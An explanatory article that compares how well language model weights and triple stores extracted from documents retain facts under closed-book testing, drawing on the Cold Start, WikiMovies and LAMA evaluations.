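# Knowledge gained from reading text: language model weights compared with extracted triples under closed-book testing

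## Two ways to keep what was read, and one way to test both

Software can store the facts it reads in documents in two forms. The first is a language model, a neural network trained to predict words. Each training text slightly changes the model's numerical parameters, or weights, and what the model can answer from those weights alone is called its parametric knowledge. The second is a triple store, also called a knowledge base or knowledge graph. It is a searchable collection of facts in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Dante, born in, Florence).

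*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relation types, and a set of triples (*s*, *r*, *o*), where *s* and *o* are entities and *r* is a relation type. Most large knowledge bases also have a schema, a hand-made list of the entity and relation types they permit. A schema keeps answers consistent and easy to check, but it excludes types its makers did not foresee.

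Both language model weights and extracted triples can be tested by taking the document away and asking questions about it. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) made the first direct comparison, partly because a triple store needs several extraction steps, each with its own errors, whereas a language model needs only the text.

### From a sentence to triples

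An invented example reads, "Marta Oliveira, born in Porto, founded the Lisbon firm Navarq in 1998. She sold it nine years later." A classical pipeline processes these two sentences in six steps.

1. A name finder marks "Marta Oliveira" as a person, "Porto" and "Lisbon" as places, "Navarq" as an organisation and "1998" as a date.
2. Coreference resolution works out that "she" means Oliveira and "it" means Navarq.
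3. Entity linking decides which person, place or thing each name refers to, for instance which of several Marta Oliveiras already in the store.
4. Relation extraction turns the wording into triples: (Marta Oliveira, born in, Porto), (Marta Oliveira, founded, Navarq), (Navarq, based in, Lisbon), (Navarq, founded in, 1998).
5. The system stores the triples and merges any that repeat a fact.
6. When someone asks "Who founded Navarq?", software translates the question into a lookup, (?, founded, Navarq), and returns whatever fills the gap.

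A fact can drop out at any step, and later steps cannot bring it back. Adel and Schütze (2019), in *Type-aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Slot Filling*, measured these losses in a system that searched a large document collection for fixed relations, such as a person's employer. The documents it retrieved covered 78.82% of the correct answers. After entity linking, a cut to the 100 best documents, sentence selection and name finding, 59.64% remained for the relation extractor. Without coreference resolution, the figure fell to 56.23%. Because this system ran its steps afresh for each question, some of the loss came from document search, and a store built from the whole collection would avoid that part. Adel and Schütze also checked 120 of the system's wrong answers by hand. They traced 61% to the relation extractor and 21% to the step that finds candidate names, which for instance took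 the company Heinz for a person. If a name finder took Navarq for a surname, the system would miss the fact that Oliveira founded the company.

*Impact of Coreference Resolution on Slot Filling* (2017) describes two ways that pronoun errors do damage. A wrong link can attach the sale of Navarq to some other woman in the article. If the software links "she" only to other pronouns and never to a name, the system drops the sentence. In *Inside CORE-KG* (2025), a pipeline without coreference resolution stored one road under "Interstate Highway 35", "I-35" and "Interstate", which separated the facts about it. Misspellings split entities in the same way. In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025), which dealt with scanned books, misspellings made up 67% of the errors in one set of extracted relations and none in two others. In those two,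 49% and 28% of the errors redirected a link to a different entity already in the graph. A redirected link is worse than a split entity because it yields a false answer, while a split entity tends to yield none.

Relation extraction can also merge several facts into one triple. *KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence with four measurements of an asteroid, from which the extractor ClausIE produced a single triple. The equivalent here would be (Marta Oliveira, founded, the Lisbon firm Navarq in 1998), where a lookup for the founding year would find nothing. ClausIE made this error even though it had the best score of the eight extractors on two of the three test sets.

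Large language models now do much of this work, and they rarely invent triples. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on extracting triples from 17 articles about children's mental well-being. A judge model rated GPT-5.4's accuracy at 4.83 out of 5 and scored all seven models above 4.9 for relevance. But the graphs were badly fragmented. After GPT-5.4's first pass, the largest connected cluster held 0.4% of the entries, so a search starting from one fact can seldom reach another.

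*Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025) addresses such faults with rules from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. A language model first proposes triples such as (Marta Oliveira, founded, Navarq), with qualifiers for details such as time and place (here, point in time 1998). The system then checks which of 2,464 Wikidata relations are allowed to connect a person to a company, and the model chooses among those. Finally, the system compares each name with the entries already in the store and merges the ones that match.

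Errors also occur in the last step, when the system turns a question into a lookup, so it can miss a correct triple that is in the store. *PNEL* (2020) describes a system that matches the names in a question to entries in a knowledge graph. The right entry was missing from the 50 best search candidates in 24.7% of cases, and ranking the candidates lost another 23.7 points.

### From a sentence to weights

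For a language model the same sentence is a string of words to predict. Let the training text be the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. At each position the network turns the preceding words into a vector **h**, and from that vector computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}), \qquad p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t+\mathbf{b})$$

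where **W** and **b** are weights and softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model gives "Porto" a probability of 0.01 after "Marta Oliveira, born in", that word adds about 4.6 to the sum. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, it adds about 0.1. Models of the BERT type hide a word in the middle and predict it from the words on both sides, with the same kind of loss.

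Pretraining uses this loss to train a model from scratch on a large body of text. Continued pretraining applies the same loss to new documents so that an existing model absorbs them. It is the closest equivalent to reading a particular document. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a task, such as question and answer pairs.

The training objective has no term for facts, so "Porto" counts for as much as "in". Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) point out in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that this objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any given fact.

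A fact that the model learns has no single location in its weights. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a set of layers, the network's successive processing stages, that still produced the answer "German" when the signals at all other layers were replaced with those from a prompt about Bill Gates, but failed if any layer was removed from the set. Most sets contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one alternative set that also worked. Engineers can still edit single facts into weights, by the thousand according to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026). Hochman and colleagues suspect that such edits work by changing a stage the computation has to pass through, which need not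 be where the knowledge is stored.

Facts in a language model's weights have no address to look up, so a question works only if its wording leads the network to the right continuation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions, discarded paraphrases whose meaning had changed, and tested 13 models on the rest with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but for some models up to 23% of the questions changed grade (right, wrong or not attempted) between the original wording and the majority of its paraphrases. Models often answered at least one wording correctly, which Faghih and colleagues take as a sign that the knowledge is present and retrieval is unreliable. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each extra wording gives the model another chance.

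Reciting a training text word for word is a different ability from answering questions about it. A model may correctly complete "Marta Oliveira, born in" but fail to answer "Which city does Navarq's founder come from?". In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents and found that the conditions that favour reciting may differ from those that favour learning facts. Bare lists of the facts raised question-answering accuracy least, and varied documents raised it more.

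### What closed-book means for each form

Roberts and colleagues borrowed the term "closed-book" from school exams. In a closed-book test, a language model has only its weights and the question, while a triple system has only its triples and the question. If either can consult the source text, the test is open-book.

The usual open-book setup for models is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step adds relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) used a standard version that splits documents into chunks of about 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each chunk and the question into vectors, and gives the model the ten chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. Some experiments skip the search and give the model the gold context, the passage known to contain the answer, to show how well it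 would answer with perfect retrieval.

Many triple systems are open-book, even if they aren't labeled that way, because they keep a pointer from each triple to its source and fetch the passage along with the fact. Han and colleagues tested triples with and without their source text on Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries. Measured by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100, triples alone scored 34.28, triples with their source text 50.27, and plain RAG 64.78. Only about 65.5% of the answer entities were in the graph.

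Better extraction may close much of that gap. Chepurova and colleagues also withheld the text, and their triples reached an F1 of 76.0 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one fact. The triples-only system of Han and colleagues scored 25.02 on HotpotQA. The two experiments used different answering models, passage collections and matching rules, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of extraction alone.

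### Four conditions for a fair comparison

Both systems must have read the same text, or the test will measure how much each one read. For example, a model trained on much of the web may have seen Oliveira mentioned on fifty pages, while the triple extractor saw one article.

Neither method may have access to the text during the test. Testing the triples needs particular care because, in the experiments of Han and of Chepurova, a language model read the triples and composed the answer. On questions about well-known people, that model could use knowledge in its own weights to supply facts missing from the graph, and the test would wrongly attribute those facts to the triples.

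The test questions must be new, and their answers must not be guessable from word statistics. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that, in three popular question sets, 58% to 72% of the test answers also occurred among the training answers. Between 28% and 34% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in training. A program that returned the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7% on Natural Questions. A model that has read nothing about Marta Oliveira may still answer Porto or Lisbon because the name looks Portuguese. Safavi and Koutra review several studies in which BERT used such cues.

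Kirchenbauer and colleagues dealt with both leaks by inventing the events. A language model wrote questions and documents about them, in five styles ranging from news article to blog post. The same model answered each question with and without the document, and for the multiple-choice tests the researchers kept only questions it could not answer without the document. Even so, some of their results suggest that a trained model may rely more on the general distribution of the invented texts than on the individual facts.

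Both systems must be scored by the same rule. The common choice is exact match, which ignores capitalization, articles, punctuation and extra spaces but otherwise requires the answer to be identical to the reference. It suits triples, whose objects are often copied from the text, better than a model's free-form answers. Roberts and colleagues reread 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong and judged only 62% of them truly wrong. The rest were correct answers phrased differently ("April 15th" for "April 15"), correct answers missing from the reference list, or responses to questions that could not be answered without a date or an article for context. Chepurova and colleagues accept any alternative name recorded in their graph, which is more lenient than scoring a model by exact match.

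The experiments also use precision at 1 (P@1), the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct, and P@10, which accepts a correct answer anywhere in the top ten. If Oliveira was born in Porto and a model ranks "Lisbon" first and "Porto" second, it scores 0 on P@1 and 1 on P@10. A relation can have several correct answers, as when Oliveira founded three firms, so Petroni and colleagues remove the other correct answers from the ranking before they score each fact.

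The frequency baseline always gives the most common answer for a relation. If 30 of 100 firms in a collection are based in Lisbon, it scores 30% on "Where is this firm based?" without using any information about the individual firm. A system's score of 32% on that question is therefore almost no evidence that it has stored where particular firms are based.

### Questions that should suit one form or the other

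Single facts, such as the year Navarq was founded, should suit a triple store, since one mention and one successful extraction are enough. A model usually needs more than one mention. Earlier studies reviewed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues link a model's success on questions about an entity to how often the entity occurs in the training text, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* adds that the fact must have appeared in diverse forms. An empty lookup shows that the triple store lacks the fact, whereas a model that is unsure tends to produce a plausible falsehood. On questions with no answer in the documents, the triples-only system of Han and colleagues correctly declined 98.67% of the time. Some of that success came from facts missing from its graph, since it scored 41.24% across all question types in the same set, against 67.02% for RAG.

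A triple store can answer a question in either direction, because (Marta Oliveira, founded, ?) and (?, founded, Navarq) match the same row. This is harder for a language model's weights. In the example sentence, Oliveira's name comes before the firm's, so a model that reads left to right is trained to predict "Navarq" from "Marta Oliveira" but not the reverse. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* calls this directional knowledge, meaning that training on "A is B" does not by itself let a model answer "B is A". Text that states the fact in both orders would remove this limitation.

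Answering "In which city was the founder of Navarq born?" takes two steps. A triple store needs two lookups, so it must contain both triples. In the tests of Adel and Schütze, one configuration found 28.23% of the correct answers to the first step and 7.00% of those to the second, close to the 8% expected if the two steps were independent. For a language model, the risk is in combining the two facts. Safavi and Koutra report mixed results for BERT-type models that had to combine facts, though current models can write out the intermediate answer, which splits the question into two easier ones.

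Some facts fit none of the relations in a schema. Suppose the article adds that Oliveira started Navarq because two shipyards had refused to hire her. A schema with relations for founder, place and date has no relation for her motive. An extractor without a schema can make up a relation, but the lookup then succeeds only if the question software chooses the same label. Chen and colleagues warn that language models may also oversimplify conditional statements and relationships among more than two things. Training applies the same prediction loss to the clause about the shipyards as to any other text, so a model has about as much chance of learning the motive as the date. The question "Why did Oliveira start a firm?" should therefore favour the weights, although a person has to mark the answer because exact match is of little use for it.

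## Testing triples extracted from documents (Cold Start and WikiMovies)

In the 2010s, two projects measured how many facts are kept when software extracts triples from documents. Cold Start, a yearly competition, used questions to test knowledge bases that teams had extracted from tens of thousands of documents. In WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films, the same neural network answered from curated triples, from extracted triples and from the original pages. Neither project tested how well a language model trained on the same documents could answer from its weights.

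### The Cold Start task

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran Cold Start as part of its Text Analysis Conference from 2012 to 2017, according to Ellis, Getman and Strassel, in *TAC KBP Cold Start Comprehensive Evaluation Data 2012-2017*. It was called Cold Start because each system began with a schema but no triples. NIST's *Cold Start Knowledge Base Population at TAC 2017 Task Description* (2017) sets out the rules for the final year. Teams received about 90,000 previously unreleased news reports and forum discussions in English, Spanish and Chinese. The schema had 41 ordinary relations, such as a person's employer or a company's founder, and also covered events and who likes or dislikes whom. Each team submitted a file of triples, with a confidence score for each fact and a pointer to the passage supporting it. Human assessors checked facts against these passages.

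NIST then ran its queries on the file. The teams had not seen the queries and could not return to the documents, so any fact missing from the triples was lost. This made Cold Start a closed-book test of the triple store. To stop systems from answering from other sources, NIST mostly asked about people and organisations with no Wikipedia article, and the rules barred teams from filling in relations from existing databases such as Freebase. In a parallel variant called slot filling, teams received the queries and searched the documents for each answer, much as the system of Adel and Schütze did.

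A query started from one mention of a name at an exact position in a document, for example "the Bart Simpson mentioned in Document 42". Software then searched the team's store for the entity with a mention at that position. If the team's name finder had missed that mention, the query returned no answer, even if the store held many facts about Bart from other documents. To reduce this problem, NIST started the same query from several mentions.

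Ellis, Getman and colleagues report in *Overview of Linguistic Resources for the TAC KBP 2015 Evaluations* that the annotators who wrote the 2015 queries chose aliases and other ambiguous names as mentions whenever they could. They then added texts containing similar names to bring the collection to about 50,000 documents. A store that confused two people with similar names would give wrong answers.

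A query followed one or two relations from the starting name. "What is June McCarthy's age?" takes one step, and "What are the ages of Bart Simpson's siblings?" takes two. If a store lists Lisa, aged 8, and Milhouse, aged 10, as Bart's siblings, assessors check Lisa's age but count Milhouse's as wrong without checking it, because he is not Bart's brother. A correct answer reached through a false relation also fails. Maggie is Patty Bouvier's niece because she is the daughter of Patty's sister Marge. A store that makes Maggie the daughter of another sister, Selma, gets no credit for naming her as Patty's niece. NIST justified this strictness by saying that other programs would use the output without a person checking it.

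The rules also required a store to include each relation between two entities in both directions. A store with (Navarq, founded by, Marta Oliveira) also needed (Marta Oliveira, organisations founded, Navarq). NIST's validation script could add most missing inverses.

### How NIST scored the answers

Assessors pooled the answers from all the systems and from human annotators, judged each one, and grouped the answers that named the same thing. If a store returned both "Maggie Simpson" and "Margaret Simpson" as separate nieces, the repeat counted as wrong. From these judgments NIST computed

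$$P = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{spurious}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *spurious* counts wrong, inexact and repeated answers and *reference* is the number of distinct correct answers in the pool. A correct answer that neither a system nor a person found is not in the pool, so the reported recall *R* may be higher than the true share of facts retained.

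About half of the 2,557 queries in 2015 had no known answer. The annotators made these automatically by replacing the relation in a real query with another one. *KBP 2017 Cold Start KB Construction and Slot Filling* (Dang and Rajput, 2017) defines F1 only over queries with a known correct answer. On that measure, a store's score was the same whether it returned wrong answers to the other queries or correctly returned none.

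In 2017 the main measure became a form of average precision, which rewards a system for ranking its best answers first. Software sorted each system's answers by confidence, multiplying the confidences of both steps for a two-step answer. Each answer at rank *r* then received a value *v* between 0 and 1. A wrong answer got 0, and a correct one got a share that depended on how many of the known supporting documents the system had cited, up to a limit of three. For a query with *N* correct answers,

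$$AP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r:\,v_r>0}\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i$$

Dang and Rajput work through a query with four correct answers. The system ranked two of them first and second, with values of 0.67 and 1, above four answers that each had a value of 0. Its score was (0.67 + 1.67/2)/4, or 0.375. Because it missed two of the four correct answers, it could not have scored above 0.5.

### Cold Start results for software and people

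NIST's *KBP Results (Cold Start)* gives the 2012 scores of a team from Johns Hopkins University. Its best run returned 971 answers to the first step of the queries. Of these, 466 were correct, and the reference list contained 904 answers, so precision was 48%, recall was 52% and F1 was 0.497. F1 fell to 0.255 at the second step and was 0.363 over both steps.

Most of the fall came from precision, which dropped to 18%, while recall dropped only to 42%. Of the 1,618 answers the run returned at the second step, 838 were wrong because of errors at the first. Without them, second-step precision would have been about 38%. One false triple can produce many wrong answers in a two-step query. If a store wrongly lists someone as Bart's sibling, it also returns everything it holds about that person's schools or employers.

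Some of the loss occurs before any relation is extracted. In 2016 the best English system at finding names and assigning them a type, from the company BBN, detected 59.8% of the mentions it should have (Dang and Rajput, 2016, *Cold Start 2016*).

People also missed many answers. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania wrote the queries, and its annotators searched the same documents by hand. In 2014, Ellis and colleagues report, the annotators had a precision of 91%, a recall of 46% and an F1 of 62%. The reference list combines human and system answers, so the other 54% of the known answers came only from software. Human recall fell in 2015, to 32% (with an F1 of 46%) according to the paper's text, but to 19% (with an F1 of 30%) according to one of its tables. Ellis and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger number of queries and a new procedure in which annotators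 wrote many linked queries at once, which left them less attention for finding further answers.

Human scores are therefore a poor upper bound on how much a perfect store would contain, but they give a sense of scale. Al-Badrashiny, Bolton and colleagues, in *Cross-lingual Cold-Start Knowledge Base Construction*, describe TinkerBell, which by their account performed best in all the cross-lingual tasks of 2017 and was the only entry to build a complete knowledge base for every language and task. With one supporting document counted per fact, TinkerBell scored 13.32% over all steps, against 59.77% for the human annotators. With up to three documents counted, the scores were 7.56% and 47.1%. Cold Start was harder by then, with events, opinions and three languages, so these scores are not evidence of a decline from 2012.

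The best software did better than people on some questions. NIST marks the Consortium's run as manual in its list of participants, and Dang and Rajput place that run first on most measures. But they list TinkerBell and Stanford University's system ahead of it on second-step questions about the ordinary relations in English, scored by F1. A program that has processed every document can find an answer that a person using a search tool never comes across.

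### Three versions of the same film facts

A low Cold Start score does not show how much easier the questions would have been with a perfect store or with the documents at hand. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, designed WikiMovies to make both comparisons. They collected the titles and opening sections of about 17,000 Wikipedia articles on films and prepared three sources of knowledge:

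- **Curated triples** from two film databases, with nine relations such as director, writer, language and release year.
- **Extracted triples**, which software produced from the Wikipedia articles.
- **The articles themselves.**

Miller and colleagues kept only curated triples whose entities also appear in the articles, so that the questions could be answered from either source. They wrote the questions by inserting names from the curated triples into patterns that people had written for an earlier dataset, such as "What movies did [actor] star in?" The questions fall into 13 types, with about 96,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. No test question was a rewording of a training question.

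The extraction pipeline used standard tools of the time, with some tuning for films. Coreference software first replaced words such as "he" and "the film" with the names they referred to. A semantic role labeller, which works out who did what to whom in a sentence, then paired each verb with its subject and object. The pipeline deleted words that were not known entities, reduced variants such as "stars" and "starring" to a single form, and appended the film's title to each triple.

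This method's output for the film *Blade Runner* includes the usable triple "Hampton Fancher written Blade Runner", but also the faulty "special police, Blade retired Blade Runner", which comes from a sentence about police officers, known as Blade Runners, who hunt down androids.

### The key-value memory network

One neural network answered the questions from all three sources. Its memory is a list of key-value pairs. The network compares the keys with the question and uses the values to produce the answer. For the triple (Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott), the key is "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value is "Ridley Scott".

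An index first narrows the memory to pairs whose key shares at least one fairly rare word with the question. The network then gives each remaining pair *i* a weight, a step called addressing, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights, a step called reading:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{A}\Phi_X(x)\cdot \mathbf{A}\Phi_K(k_i)\big), \qquad \mathbf{o} = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{A}\Phi_V(v_i)$$

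Here *x* is the question, and *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and the value. Each Φ turns its input into a list of features, such as which words occur in it, and the matrix **A** turns that list into a short vector. Training adjusts **A** so that the vector for a question containing "directed" is close to the vectors for keys containing the relation "directed by". For "Who directed Blade Runner?", nearly all the weight should go to one pair, and **o** is then close to the vector for Ridley Scott.

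The network adds **o** to the question vector **q** and multiplies the sum by another trained matrix, which gives a new question vector **q**₂ = **R**₁(**q** + **o**). It can then address the memory again with what it has just found. After a fixed number of rounds *H* (two in the best version for reading articles), it compares the final vector with every candidate answer *y* and returns the one with the highest score:

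$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{q}_{H+1}^{\top}\,\mathbf{B}\Phi_Y(y)\big)$$

Because the network searches only the keys, Miller and colleagues stored every triple twice. The question "What did Ridley Scott direct?" would not match the key "Blade Runner, directed by", which does not contain Scott's name, so the second copy has the key "Ridley Scott, directed by (reversed)" and the value "Blade Runner". Storing reversed copies doubles the size of the memory but does not require reading the documents again.

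For the articles, each key was a window of seven words centred on a name, and the value was either that name or the title of the article. In development tests, storing whole sentences gave 52.4% and storing windows gave 66.8%. Adding the titles raised this to 74.1%, and also marking the central word of each window raised it to 76.9%.

### Results for curated triples, extracted triples and text

On the test questions, the network's P@1 was 93.9% with curated triples, 68.3% with extracted triples and 76.2% with the articles. An earlier memory network without separate keys and values reached 78.5% with the same curated triples, so a triple store's score depends heavily on the software that reads it.

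Miller and colleagues also trained a model that had no knowledge source and only learned to associate questions with answers. It scored 54.4%. One likely reason is that all the questions come from the same curated triples. A training question that asks who directed *Blade Runner* reveals part of the answer to a test question about what Ridley Scott directed, and the rule against rewordings does not exclude such pairs. Over this baseline, the curated triples added 39.5 points, the articles 21.8 and the extracted triples 13.9, so the extracted triples provided about a third of the benefit of the curated ones.

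The scores by question type show where the pipeline lost the most compared with reading the articles directly.

| Question (given → asked for) | Curated triples | Extracted triples | Articles | Articles minus extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film → language | 96 | 62 | 84 | 22 |
| Writer → film | 97 | 72 | 91 | 19 |
| Actor → film | 93 | 66 | 83 | 17 |
| Film → IMDb rating | 94 | 75 | 92 | 17 |
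| Tag → film | 85 | 35 | 49 | 14 |
| Film → year | 95 | 75 | 89 | 14 |
| Director → film | 90 | 78 | 91 | 13 |
| Film → writer | 95 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| Film → director | 93 | 76 | 79 | 3 |
| Film → genre | 97 | 84 | 86 | 2 |
| Film → tags | 94 | 47 | 48 | 1 |
| Film → actors | 91 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Film → IMDb votes | 92 | 92 | 92 | 0 |

The extracted triples scored 13 to 19 points below the articles on questions that gave a person and asked for a film, but the gap was at most 3 points when the question gave the film and asked for the person. Miller and colleagues suggest that coreference errors may explain the losses on questions that start from a person. The network reading the articles also had an easier task on those questions, because it could find the person's name near a suitable word and return the page title, whereas the pipeline needed to have already extracted a correct triple from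 that sentence.

Questions that ask for a writer or an actor were hard to answer from the articles. Miller and colleagues note that the answer probably occurs only once or a few times in the collection, while a question about a person's films often has several acceptable answers. Questions about tags such as "dystopian" were hard to answer from either source because a tag can refer to almost any word in an article.

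The identical scores for IMDb votes are suspicious. The database sorts films into a few bands, such as "famous" and "unknown", and the opening of a Wikipedia article is unlikely to mention these. Most likely one band is so common that a frequency baseline would also score about 92%. The scores for IMDb ratings may have the same weakness.

Miller and colleagues also found that only 56% of the subject–object pairs in the extracted triples matched a curated triple. Some of the remaining 44% are correct, since articles contain true facts that do not fit any of the nine curated relations, but the unmatched pairs were of little use for these questions.

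### Which features of text cause the loss

To find out why text is harder to use than triples, Miller and colleagues generated artificial articles from the curated triples. For example, a template turned the release year of *Blade Runner* into "Blade Runner came out in 1982". Every fact was therefore in the text, and the researchers could add one difficulty at a time.

| Source read by the network | Correct answers (%) |
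|---|---|
| Curated triples | 93.9 |
| One sentence template per relation | 82.9 |
| Many templates per relation | 80.0 |
| One template, with the film's name often replaced by "it" | 76.0 |
| One template, with facts often joined into one sentence | 74.0 |
| Many templates, with both difficulties | 72.5 |
| Real Wikipedia articles | 76.2 |

Putting the facts into the simplest sentences lowered the score by 11 points, because the network then had to identify which words were the subject, the relation and the object. Varied wording lowered it by only about 3 points more, while pronouns lowered it by about 7 and joined facts by about 9. The hardest artificial articles scored below the real Wikipedia articles, possibly because they contained more pronouns and joined sentences.

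This experiment tested the network's reading and did not run the extraction pipeline on the artificial articles, but the pipeline had to deal with the same features of language. A network reading the articles needs to interpret a difficult pronoun only when a question depends on it, and it may find the same fact in another sentence. An extractor has to interpret the pronoun before any question is asked, and a wrong interpretation stays in the store.

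### What WikiMovies measures

The extracted and curated triples are both closed-book sources, and the same network read them in the same format. The 25.6-point gap between them is therefore the best estimate of the loss from extraction in this experiment. Some of that loss may come from facts the articles never stated, since a name can appear in an article without the relation a question asks about.

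The extracted triples scored 7.9 points lower than the articles, which is the accuracy lost by discarding the pages after extraction. The article condition is an open-book test, so its score of 76.2% reflects how well a 2016 network could read, not how much a model would remember after training on those pages. Results on the artificial articles also suggest that this network missed many facts that were in the text, so a better reader could have widened the gap between the pages and the triples. The model that scored 54.4% is the closest to a test of knowledge in weights, but it was trained on questions and answers, never on the articles.

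Large language models now do much of the work in these pipelines, so the losses of the 2010s extractors do not apply to current ones. Current extractors need separate tests of how much of an article their triples retain.

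## BERT against a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia (LAMA)

Cold Start and WikiMovies did not test the knowledge in a language model's weights. Petroni and colleagues did so in 2019 with LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences made from known facts. They compared six pretrained language models with a store of triples that software had extracted from Wikipedia sentences. The best model, BERT-large, had 340 million parameters and was trained on about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. It scored about as well as the extracted triples, and Petroni and colleagues suggested that models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to extracted knowledge bases.

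### From a triple to a fill-in-the-blank sentence

For each relation in the main sets of facts, the researchers wrote one sentence template by hand. The template for place of birth is "[S] was born in [O]", where S is the subject and O is the object. To test the triple (Dante, born in, Florence), software inserts "Dante" and leaves the object blank. The model gives each candidate word a probability of filling the blank, and LAMA counts the fact as known if "Florence" has the highest probability. The researchers did not fine-tune the models for this task, so a correct answer has to come from pretraining.

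LAMA's fill-in-the-blank format suits BERT, which learned mainly by filling in hidden words. It suits left-to-right models less well, because they predict a word only from the words before it. In "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", such a model cannot use the word "position" to fill the blank. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate how much left-to-right models recall, so the low LAMA scores of the two left-to-right models are weak evidence about their knowledge.

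Every answer had to be a single token, such as "Florence" but not "New York", because longer answers would have forced the researchers to choose search settings that themselves affect the score. They also restricted the candidates to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies share, because ranking the right word first is harder among ELMo's 800,000 tokens than among BERT's 30,000. These rules made the comparison between models fairer, but they left out facts that can easily be stored as triples. Petroni and colleagues dropped two relations because most of their answers had several tokens.

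### The four sources of facts

| Source | Facts | Relations | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | Facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia: place of birth, date of birth and place of death |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 41 | Wikidata triples that software matched to Wikipedia sentences, with at most 1,000 facts per relation |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | Common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly" |
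| SQuAD | 305 | – | Questions about Wikipedia passages, rewritten by hand as statements with a blank |

Only Google-RE and T-REx allow a comparison with extracted triples, because each of their facts comes with a Wikipedia sentence that states it. T-REx matched its facts to sentences automatically, with a reported accuracy of 97.8% on a test sample.

On ConceptNet, BERT-large had a P@1 of 19.2%, against 4.8% for the frequency baseline. On SQuAD, its P@1 was 17.4%, against 37.5% for DrQA, an open-book system that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the articles it finds. The gap was much smaller on P@10, where DrQA scored 63.5% and BERT-large 57.1%, so BERT-large often ranked the right word in the top ten but not first.

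### The extractor and its oracle

Petroni and colleagues extracted the triples with a 2017 relation extractor that its developers had trained on part of Wikipedia. They ran it on the sentences that state the test facts and stored the triples it produced. To answer a question, they looked up the subject in the store and ranked the objects listed under the right relation by the extractor's confidence.

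The result depended heavily on entity linking. A simple version matched names by exact spelling, so a triple about "Oliveira" could not answer a question about "Marta Oliveira". The other used an "oracle" with access to the correct answers. If the extractor had found any triple with the right relation in a sentence, the oracle linked that triple's subject and object to the correct ones.

The oracle is generous to the extractor. Suppose the extractor reads the invented sentence "Marta Oliveira, born in Porto, founded the Lisbon firm Navarq in 1998" and wrongly produces the triple (Navarq, born in, Lisbon). The oracle would link Navarq to Marta Oliveira and Lisbon to Porto, so the store would still answer correctly when asked where she was born. The oracle score therefore measures how often the extractor detected the right relation in a sentence, even if it attached the relation to the wrong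 names. A real entity linker would do worse than the oracle, though probably better than matching names by exact spelling.

### Results by source and type of relation

The table gives P@1 in percent, averaged over relations.

| Facts | Frequency baseline | Extractor, simple linking | Extractor, oracle linking | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google-RE, all** | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Place of birth | 4.6 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
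| Date of birth | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Place of death | 6.8 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| **T-REx, all** | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| One-to-one (2 relations) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one (23 relations) | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many (16 relations) | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 24.3 |

BERT-large beat the simple extractor everywhere and roughly tied with the oracle version. All the scores on Google-RE were low, and on dates of birth neither BERT-large nor the extractor beat the frequency baseline.

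The one-to-one result covers only 937 facts in two relations, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, identify as "capital" and "capital of". Capitals are probably among the facts that Wikipedia repeats most often. Without these two relations, the T-REx average would be 30.1% for BERT-large and 35.0% for the oracle extractor.

On many-to-many relations, such as which countries share a border, BERT-large scored only 2.3 points above the frequency baseline and 12.4 points below the oracle extractor.

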